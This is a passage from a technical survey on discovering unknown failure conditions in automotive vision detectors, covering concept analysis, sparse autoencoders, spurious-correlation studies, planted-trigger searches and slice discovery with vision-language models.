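Schwalbe and colleagues warn that networks may do worse on animals crossing a road, because animals in photographs usually stand among vegetation. Their figures give this worry little support. The fox lost at most 2.4% on roads, and the boar and the cow lost nothing. The largest drop in the table, 9.7%, is also modest in absolute terms and would lower a typical IoU from 0.45 to about 0.41. Cluttered backgrounds did much more harm, with the fox losing about 15% in engine rooms.

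The figures are averages over seven networks, so a single detector could have a stronger bias. The networks also did worse on signs and cars on roads, where such objects belong. An engineer who reasoned only from where objects usually appear would not have predicted this, which is a reason to measure the bias.

A drop in a concept vector's performance can come from the example pictures used to train it or from the network, and the remedy differs. To tell which, Schwalbe and colleagues retrained the vectors on pictures with random backgrounds. If this removes the drop, the example pictures caused it and the detector may be fine. If the drop remains, the network may encode the object less well against that background. One new background per picture was enough for this check. The retrained vectors did better on unfamiliar backgrounds and lost little or no performance on the original ones.

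The study measured how well vectors mark an object, but not how often a detector misses one. Schwalbe and colleagues say it is an open question whether the biases can be used to construct cases in which the network fails. Constructing such cases would be the step from an insufficiency to a triggering condition. This would not be hard, since an engineer could run the same pasted pictures through the whole detector and count the misses.

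### Checking detections against concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from them. Such a model could also check a detector's output while the car is driving. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the model finds no head, torso or legs in the box, the report is implausible.

Keser (2023) proposed developing such checks in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, a plan for a doctorate at Continental and the Technical University of Munich. Keser points out that a checker running beside the detector acts only when the detector reports something. It can therefore catch a false report of a pedestrian, but not a pedestrian the detector has missed. Keser planned a later stage that would reduce misses by building the concepts into the detector itself.

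For ISO 21448, the checker's log may be as useful as its warnings. A falsely detected pedestrian can make the car brake unnecessarily, which is hazardous when another car follows closely. If a fleet recorded every detection that failed the check, engineers could look for what those scenes had in common.

Concept analysis works only if the concepts are reliable. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, describe a known weakness called leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains how this can happen in a model that identifies birds. The score for "curved beak" may track other signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, and the model then learns to use the score as evidence of the species. One way to check for this is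 to cover the beak and see whether the score changes. An engineer could do the same with a pedestrian's legs and the score for "legs".

Some false detections would pass the check even if every concept worked perfectly. For example, a person pictured in an advertisement on a truck has a head, a torso and legs. Lee and colleagues suggest that telling such pictures from real pedestrians requires concepts of movement over time, which researchers had barely studied by 2024.

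### Concepts that nobody has named

The methods described so far require the analyst to choose concepts such as "legs" or "pavement" in advance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this is restrictive when nobody knows all the relevant visual cues beforehand. That is normally the case when searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. Supervised concept analysis can show that a listed factor has an unexpected effect, but it can't identify factors the analyst didn't list.

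The unsupervised method ACE, from 2019, needs no labels. It cuts pictures into small regions, runs the regions through the network and groups those with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept. CRAFT and a related method called ICE instead split the activations into a few building blocks, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ U × W

Each row of A holds the activations for one piece of a picture, each row of W is a recurring pattern, and U gives the amount of each pattern in each piece. For example, if the patterns are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), a piece with activations (4, 2, 6) contains two units of the first and three of the second. A person then looks at the pieces with the largest amounts of a pattern and tries to name the pattern.

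Naming the patterns can undo much of the benefit. Mikriukov and colleagues used ICE to extract 30 patterns from YOLOv5, inspected them and kept the three that matched "legs", "head" and "torso". This suited their purpose, and some of the other patterns were duplicates. But in a search for unknown conditions, the patterns that match no familiar word might be the most interesting, like the HUDD clusters with visible teeth that fitted nothing on the researchers' list. Lee and colleagues caution that some extracted patterns may have no meaning a person can recognise.

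One advantage of extracted vectors is that they start without a name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers examine them closely, because they must work out what the vectors mean, but rarely question a vector they trained to represent "car".

Recent work mostly uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of many learned directions:

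x ≈ D × z

The columns of D are the directions, and z gives the strength of each. Training forces most entries of z to be zero, so each picture activates only a few units, and ideally each unit stands for one concept. There can be more than 100,000 units (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026), which is far too many to name by hand.

Researchers often have a language model name what each unit detects. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a model that can interpret images receives a grid of the nine pictures that activate a unit most and describes in one sentence what the unit detects, for example "white and brown dogs". Such a name can fit all nine pictures and still omit something that matters, such as the wet grass under the dogs. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also had to discard some units as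 useless because they responded to nearly every sample or to none.

The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend on the network it analyses. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses an autoencoder to find visual concepts in a collection of pictures, but trains it on a general-purpose image network. Like the pretrained features in SAFE, its concepts describe the pictures, not what a particular detector has learned from them.

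### A sparse autoencoder inside a driving network

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied the technique to driving. The researchers, at the supplier AUMOVIO and the University of Bamberg, studied end-to-end models, which plan a path from camera images without a separate pedestrian detector. One of these models, GTRS, scores each possible path separately on avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, making progress and other criteria. The researchers placed an autoencoder with 256 units just before this scoring step.

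Several units responded to a car directly ahead, and others responded to things such as yellow road markings at left turns. Naming every unit was generally not feasible, so the researchers grouped units that responded to similar scenes.

They then traced which units influenced which scores and found that one of the "car ahead" units affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a coincidence in the data, since cars often stand close together at red lights. If the network treats a stationary car as evidence of a red light, then a red light with no car in front and a car in front that runs a red light are both potential triggering conditions. The researchers didn't test either, but both would be easy to simulate.

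When the researchers removed the rear camera input from a second network, iPad, the units' activations did not change. The network apparently did not use that camera, so a car approaching fast from behind is worth testing. Finding this did not require observing a crash or a near miss, and a list of weather and road types would not have led to it.

The researchers also set three units to zero in GTRS. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely related to it. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. It had been 0.524 before the autoencoder was added, so part of the gain made up for the loss the autoencoder caused. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car also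 drove more cautiously.

The three units therefore influenced the driving, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the units stand for. A developer could switch them off and have a safer car without learning which scenes had made it unsafe. Under ISO 21448, the hazard would remain unidentified, and nobody could check whether the change had removed it or only made it rarer.

Unsupervised extraction can also miss dangerous gaps in what a network has learned, because it lists only the concepts that are there. A detector that never learned anything about wheelchairs will probably have no wheelchair unit, and an analyst reading through all the units is unlikely to notice that one is missing. A supervised test with fifty photographs of wheelchair users could reveal the gap at once, but only if someone thought to test for wheelchairs. Adebayo and colleagues have tested whether concept methods help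 people who don't know what to look for.

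## An experiment on whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cause

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations can show an engineer that a network depends on a spurious signal she does not know about. A spurious signal is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In the paper's example, the engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she does not know that it has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the images.

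### Planting a signal

The experiment used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, the training pictures of one class had an added signal, which was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. If every X-ray of a hand from before puberty has the tag, a network can learn to recognize that class by the tag instead of the bones.

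To check that a network really depended on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the network's answer for picture x, and j is the class whose training pictures carried the signal. If the network places 1,000 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class, and adding the tag moves 900 of them into it, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

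Calculating this score is itself an intervention, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could do it without any explanation method. Explanations are therefore most valuable when nobody suspects the cause.

The study covered four attribution methods, the concept method TCAV, and training-point ranking. Training-point ranking orders the training pictures by how much the network's error on a test picture would change if each had counted more in training. If tagged X-rays rank highest, an engineer might suspect the tag.

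### Results for the three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | A good method scores | Tag | Blur |
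|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on pictures with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal networks on pictures without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks on pictures with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture but hardly marked the blur, which is consistent with the poor results of heatmap clustering on blur and darkness.

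The comparison on pictures without the signal represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her to the tag, though their numbers support this less clearly. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But the engineer has no second network to compare hers with. Two normal networks trained from different starting points might also differ this much.

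TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them, but it struggled with the blur even with such pictures. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, a statistical test showed no difference between the spurious and normal networks, so the results would not have led the engineer to suspect the tag. ACE needs no concept labels, but its way of cutting up pictures isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

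Training-point ranking was useful only if the test picture contained the signal. For spurious networks, more of the top-ranked training pictures came from the test picture's own class. People usually take this as a good sign, so the ranking could even make a bad network look reliable.

### Two hundred people judge a network

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table shows the median answers.

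| Explanation shown | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. Among people without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 out of 5. With heatmaps and TCAV, they also rated the spurious network lower than the normal one. Under ISO 21448, such doubts might justify more testing, but an engineer couldn't tell from the rating which condition to test.

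### The reply: a classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In one check, they replaced ideal heatmaps with pure noise, and the similarity to the ideal map fell only from 1.000 to 0.965, which makes the measure hard to interpret. But Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the value may depend on details such as how the maps are scaled.

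Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a classifier to judge explanations in place of the user. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that depended on the signal and 100 that did not, using simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind.

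The idea comes from information theory. For a very good classifier, measured in bits:

loss ≈ 1 − D(spurious, normal)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. It is 0 if the explanations have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so the published score is their accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

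| Pictures | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Flat shapes | Influential training pictures | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes | Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes | Heatmap | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3D shapes | Influential training pictures | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3D shapes | Extracted concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

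For the 3D shapes, heatmaps gave at least 98% accuracy even on pictures that lacked the signal and came from classes that had never carried it. A person would see nothing odd in those heatmaps.

The two studies agree that people often can't see the dependence in an explanation, but they disagree about why. Adebayo and colleagues blame the methods and call for a different kind, while Cardozo and colleagues hold that the information is there and that researchers should find ways to extract it.

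Adebayo and Cardozo also use "unknown" differently. Adebayo's engineer has never seen a network with the fault. Cardozo's classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same fault it had to detect, and an engineer who had 70 such networks would already know about the condition. The classifier also outputs only "spurious" or "normal", without identifying the signal. The result would matter more for unknown conditions if a classifier trained on networks that rely on stripes could detect networks that rely on something else.

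### Dependence where there is none

Attribution can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged pictures to normal networks, which did not depend on the tag, and compared the heatmaps with the ideal map that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients it was 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for networks that did depend on the tag. TCAV was less prone to this error.

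In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did. Only networks trained in the first condition could use the watermark as a clue, and they did much worse once the watermark stopped being informative.

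The heatmaps hardly reflected this. In all three cases, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in this importance, depending on the attribution method, while its role in training (a clue or evenly spread) explained only 2–3%. The five methods included two variants of LRP, the technique behind HUDD. The researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against an answer, so signed heatmaps might separate the networks better.

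A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. On the road, a heatmap could therefore highlight a patch of glare that the detector handles well and show little sign of darkness that makes it fail.

A related source of false alarms is a suppressor, a variable that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps the network correct another variable. For instance, a detector might use the brightness of the road to judge the colour of a coat. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that reduces these false alarms on a synthetic benchmark.

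### Searching for planted triggers

If the engineer has no picture that contains the signal, a method has to create one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested nine methods that generate or select pictures likely to produce a given output. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were patches, such as a smiley. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network output "cicada" wherever it appeared in the picture. The other four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain.

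One thousand people looked at the generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method brought people above 50% on average. No method was generally successful for styles. The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained the patches. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture much as D-RISE does, consistently marked the patches better than a simple edge detector. D-RISE may therefore be more reliable than the heatmaps that Clark and colleagues tested.

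One of the nine methods looks for natural pictures that cause errors when pasted into a scene. Casper and colleagues tried it on a problem related to missed pedestrians, looking for patches that would make the network mistake pictures of clothing for traffic objects such as a fire engine. Artificial patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. A method can therefore find many weaknesses that a car would rarely encounter.

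A competition the next year had better results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of five entries identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of them, TextCAVs, derives concept vectors from words instead of example pictures. It tried many words suggested by a language model and kept those to which the altered network was more sensitive than a clean one. The other successful entry also compared the altered network with a clean one. A carmaker has no clean version of its detector, though an older or independently trained detector might serve. Style triggers, which are the planted triggers most like fog or dusk because they change the whole picture, were still hard to identify.

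### Results from 2025 and 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps much as HUDD does. In most of their data, each group in which the misleading signal pointed the wrong way contained only 1% of the pictures. SpRAy separated the groups well when the signal was the brightness of a plain background. When the signal was a watermark of varying opacity, only 20% of the pictures SpRAy put in one rare group belonged there. When it was a person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups. Even the successes took so much tuning that the researchers doubt someone without prior knowledge could repeat them.

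SpRAy also found things the researchers had not planted. In pictures of tissue samples, it grouped images that had a black bar across them, and in the images they sampled, the bar appeared in only one class. The researchers treated this as a distraction from the signal they were looking for, but it would be a potential discovery for an engineer looking for unknown conditions.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) had more success with sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. Their system collects concepts that recur in a network's explanations and shows them to a person. It reliably uncovered shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause.

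The most promising result for driving comes from Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025). In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, they had a language-model agent propose what a network might rely on, generate or edit pictures to test the idea, and revise the idea if the results didn't fit. They tested the agent on 130 recognition systems with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. Its descriptions predicted the systems' behaviour better than those of three other automated approaches. In ten further systems with two dependencies each, the agent found both dependencies in 80% of cases when the system needed both attributes together, but in only 20% when either was enough.

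The agent also examined YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving, with no planted dependence. It found that the detector relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians and favoured views of cyclists from behind or at 45 degrees. A person crossing away from a crosswalk is therefore a potential triggering condition. Any sensible list of such conditions would already include this case, but the agent showed an effect that had not been measured. It still has to be shown that the lower scores lead to missed detections.

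Li and colleagues caution that the agent depends on its image generator, which may depict rare subjects poorly, and on the associations its language model has learned. The agent did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations. The language model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably propose better ideas.

### From shortcuts to road conditions

Nearly all of these experiments concern shortcuts, where a network has learned a cue it should not use. The results apply fairly directly to reliance on crosswalks, which is a shortcut, but many triggering conditions work differently.

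Low sun or a dirty lens removes information from the picture, so even a detector that relies only on valid cues can miss a pedestrian whose outline is lost in glare. Adebayo's blurred backgrounds don't test this failure, because the networks had learned to treat blur as evidence for an answer, whereas blur on the road removes evidence. With rare objects, the detector may have learned no cue to explain, and the training set may contain no picture for training-point ranking to find.

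Adebayo's test is also harder than an engineer's usual task in one way, because it assumes that someone who doesn't know the signal sees only pictures without it. A fleet's recorded misses do contain the condition, and heatmaps marked the tag quite well when it was present. But the test is too easy in another way, because the planted signals changed the answer for more than 85% of the pictures. A road condition that raises the miss rate from 1% to 5% would matter and would be much harder to spot.

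A more direct test would use pedestrian detectors with planted weaknesses of all three kinds. Researchers could leave people with umbrellas out of one detector's training set, make crosswalks a shortcut in another's, and add realistic glare to a third's test pictures. Engineers would receive the recorded misses without being told the cause. Half of the engineers would also get explanations, and the other half would get only the pictures. The second group is needed because, as Casper and colleagues note, people who already have the data may do just as well by looking through it themselves.

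## Naming groups of errors with vision-language models

An engineer who uses HUDD or a similar grouping tool still has to work out what the images in each group share. Since 2022, researchers have tried to automate this step with vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The task, called slice discovery, is to find subsets of the data with high error rates (error slices) and describe each in a few words. Without the description the task would be trivial, because collecting all the errors gives a subset with a 100% error rate.

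### From a cluster to a phrase

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the first method that both finds slices and describes them. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives a picture and a fitting phrase similar embeddings. Domino then finds the slices that maximise:

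ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Sⱼ is slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the tested network's prediction. With γ = 0, the formula would group images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours slices whose images share the same kind of error.

To describe a slice, Domino takes its average embedding, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Suppose the average for cars is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the average for a slice of cars is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), so the difference is (0, 0.4, 0). The phrase "car", at (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), scores 0.04, and "bus", at (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), scores 0.36, so Domino chooses "bus".

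In tests, Domino identified 36% of 1,235 slices already known to the researchers. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase correctly named 35–41% of slices, depending on the type of slice.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) checked Domino's phrases by collecting new pictures that matched them. For two versions of Domino, 62% and 33% of the phrases were nonsensical or left out the object in question. A strong image classifier failed on 7–9% of the pictures matching the remaining phrases, compared with 11% of the standard test pictures. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is a clear description, but the classifier failed on only 10% of such pictures.

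### An engineer in the loop

*VISLIX*, which researchers at Bosch developed with university colleagues, applies slice discovery to object detectors and lets an engineer correct the results. A detector can be right about one object in an image and wrong about another, so the system embeds each detection separately. It uses one crop of the object and another twice as large that includes the surroundings. In one false car detection, the box contained three barrels, and the larger crop showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

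The system groups the false and missed detections by their embeddings. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers fixed questions about each error, such as what the weather is and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5 generates up to ten more questions, writes an explanation of the error from the answers, and later summarises the explanations for each group. The engineer can edit the text, remove images, type in a suspected condition, or create a new group by outlining a region on a map of the errors.

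Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried the system on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. The system found 13 groups of errors among the car detector's 186 false detections and 209 missed cars. Some groups contained airports, buses or motorcycles, and others contained cars at exhibitions with their bonnets open. One specialist noticed a dense region in the person detector's errors that the algorithm had not picked out. It contained people with horses, and only 32% of the "person" detections there were correct. A list of weather and road types would not include horses or open bonnets.

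The specialists agreed with 65% of the explanations for groups and disagreed with 14%. Two of them found the explanations superficial. They also found labelling mistakes, including real cars that were counted as false because the annotators had not marked them.

One specialist suspected that snow harmed car detection. A query returned five false detections and eight missed cars, and the system calculated that the detector had found only 27% of the cars in this group, compared with 78% overall. With eight misses, that means the detector found three of eleven cars. The query also searches the written explanations, which exist only for errors. A correctly detected car counts only if its embedding is very close to that of an error, so the calculation may have left out many cars that the detector found in snow.

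### A plausible reason for false cars on buses

One group contained 23 false car detections, most of them on buses. GPT-3.5's summary attributed the errors to "similarities in shape, size, and color" and to buses being partly hidden. An engineer can confirm from the pictures that most of the boxes are on buses, but the causes given in the summary are guesses.

GPT-3.5 received LLaVA's answers as text, without the pictures or any information from inside the detector. Its instructions also listed possible causes, including occlusion, size and background. Almost the same reasons appear in the summaries for motorcycles mistaken for cars and sheep mistaken for dogs. These reasons would fit nearly any confusion between two objects, and a bus is not close to a car in size.

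*VISLIX* summarises only the explanations most similar to the rest of the group, to limit invented details. In the bus group, this filter removed an explanation about a computer keyboard. It could also remove a correct explanation of an unusual cause, which would be the most useful kind of explanation when searching for unknown conditions.

### Testing the slice and the reason

All 23 pictures show errors, so, as with HUDD's clusters, an engineer also has to count successes. Suppose a fresh set of pictures contains 1,000 vehicles other than cars, of which 200 are buses. The detector reports a false car on 30 of the buses (15%) and on 40 of the other 800 vehicles (5%). A standard test for the difference between two rates is:

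z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of vehicles, and p is the overall rate, here 7%. This gives z = 4.96. If buses were no different from other vehicles, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

The engineer can test the suggested reasons in the same way, by comparing buses with each other. But if she tests 100 hypotheses, some will probably pass by chance. To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for this, she sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position k with k/100 × 0.05, and keeps every hypothesis up to the last one that meets its limit. The table shows four of the 100 invented hypotheses.

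| Hypothesis | False cars if true | False cars otherwise | p-value | Position | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a bus | 30 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.0000007 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| The bus is partly hidden | 21 of 84 | 9 of 116 | 0.0008 | 2 | 0.0010 |
| The bus appears at dusk | 14 of 50 | 16 of 150 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.0015 |
| The bus is red | 12 of 60 | 18 of 140 | 0.19 | 21 | 0.0105 |

If no later hypothesis meets its limit, she keeps the first two. The data then support the part of the explanation about hidden buses but not the part about colour. The dusk hypothesis would have passed if she had tested it alone, and she shouldn't rule it out, because more pictures at dusk might confirm it. The 5% in the formula is the average share of false findings she will accept among those she keeps. In a safety analysis, overlooking a real condition can be worse than checking a false one, so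 she might accept 20%, and the dusk hypothesis would then pass.

The pictures have to be new because slice discovery selects groups for their errors, so a high error rate in the original pictures is expected. Even a convincing result shows only an association. To test whether the condition causes the errors, the engineer still has to intervene, for example by covering part of a bus in pictures that the detector handles correctly.

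### Hypotheses first, then statistics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *GH-ESD*, built a similar test into slice discovery. Their system, developed at Apple, starts with hypotheses instead of clusters:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a short description of the detector's task and lists conditions in which it might fail, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the pictures, and a language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
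3. For each hypothesis, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL receives a picture with the position of an object or error and judges whether that region matches.
4. A statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger.

The strength of the match comes from the scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" before it answers:

c = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

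If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, c is 0.88. The system sorts all regions with c above 0.5, moves a window along them, and fits a line to the errors and match strength in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

This test rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. It was inconclusive for cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few examples. Under ISO 21448, such an inconclusive case would remain a potential triggering condition.

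Taking the steepest slope can be too lenient because a window may contain as few as five regions. If their match strengths run evenly from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector fails only on the last, that one error produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the limit. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which did about as well and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

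### A benchmark of annotated slices

To evaluate the system, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors and a segmentation network on about 12,000 public photographs. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which errors belonged to each slice.

The main score is the share of a system's ten best matches for a slice that belong to that slice. On the detection slices, GH-ESD averaged 73%. The strongest competitor, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), has a language model generate attributes such as "blurry", tags the pictures with them and searches for combinations with many errors. It averaged 63%, and two older methods averaged 31% and 28%. GH-ESD also covered 90% of the annotated slices with 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666 tag combinations. However, Gemini judged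 which descriptions matched, and it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Most of the score came from Gemini's general knowledge. The hypotheses it wrote from the task description alone reached 62%, those based on the pictures reached 21%, and the two together reached 73%. Much of the method therefore resembles automatically testing a checklist that a well-read engineer could have written. The hypotheses based on the pictures are more likely to include factors that nobody would think to list.

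The next table shows the best-matching hypothesis for four of the slices.

| Annotated slice | Best-matching hypothesis | Correct among top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skips mistaken for trucks | Skips or large bins that look like a truck | 10 |
| Missed people inside cars | Out-of-focus person | 9 |
| Cars with open doors mistaken for trucks | Freight cars that look like a truck | 4 |
| Pushchairs mistaken for bicycles | Folding bicycle | 2 |

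The second row shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. The system found nearly the right pictures, but the name it gave them would lead an engineer to test the camera's focus instead of the detection of people behind glass. The way the benchmark was built may have contributed, because the researchers replaced every error outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which apparently left people inside cars as the only missed people. This replacement also means that a system gets no credit for finding a slice the three researchers overlooked.

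Zhang and colleagues then used one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a detector. Retraining on all the bicycle pictures raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100. Retraining with more weight on the types of object and picture with the largest errors, including pictures that matched the slice, raised it to 33.6. However, the second run also used a learning rate five times as high, so some of the gain may not come from the slice. Repeating the second run with a random group of pictures in place of the slice would help show how much the slice contributed.

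### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations depend on a model labelling pictures correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average error rate. Their argument is reasonable for common conditions but not for rare ones.

Suppose 1% of pedestrians carry an umbrella, and the detector misses 30% of them but only 5% of everyone else. The labelling model recognises 90% of the umbrellas and wrongly labels 5% of the other pedestrians "umbrella". Only 15% of the pedestrians labelled "umbrella" then have one, and the detector misses about 9% of the labelled group, so a sixfold increase in risk appears to be less than twofold.

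Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give a correction:

true rate = ( e₁q₀ − e₀(1 − q₁) ) / ( q₁ + q₀ − 1 )

e₁ and e₀ are the error rates for pictures with and without the label, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of those two groups that the model labelled correctly. In the umbrella example, the formula recovers the true 30%. An engineer has to check a sample by hand to estimate q₁ and q₀.

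The formula assumes that the labelling model's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. Both models may fail on a pedestrian in deep shadow. The labelling model would then leave many of the missed pedestrians out of the slice, making the slice look safer than it is. The researchers' method searches only dimensions that experts have defined in advance, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion, and measures the effects of these factors and their combinations.

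### What people conclude from slices

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. Fifteen students with some training in machine learning looked at groups of 20 pictures and described where they thought a network was failing to recognise an object. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

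For random errors, 35% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People's descriptions of Domino's groups were therefore fairly accurate, whereas Domino's automatic phrases did poorly in the test by Gao and colleagues. However, the two studies used different networks and measures.

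Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for all the slices from the two methods, so a clear theme did not indicate a correct conclusion. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a theme and leave out the successes, and they recommend showing people counterexamples. The three people who saw each slice all described the same problem in only 25% of cases.

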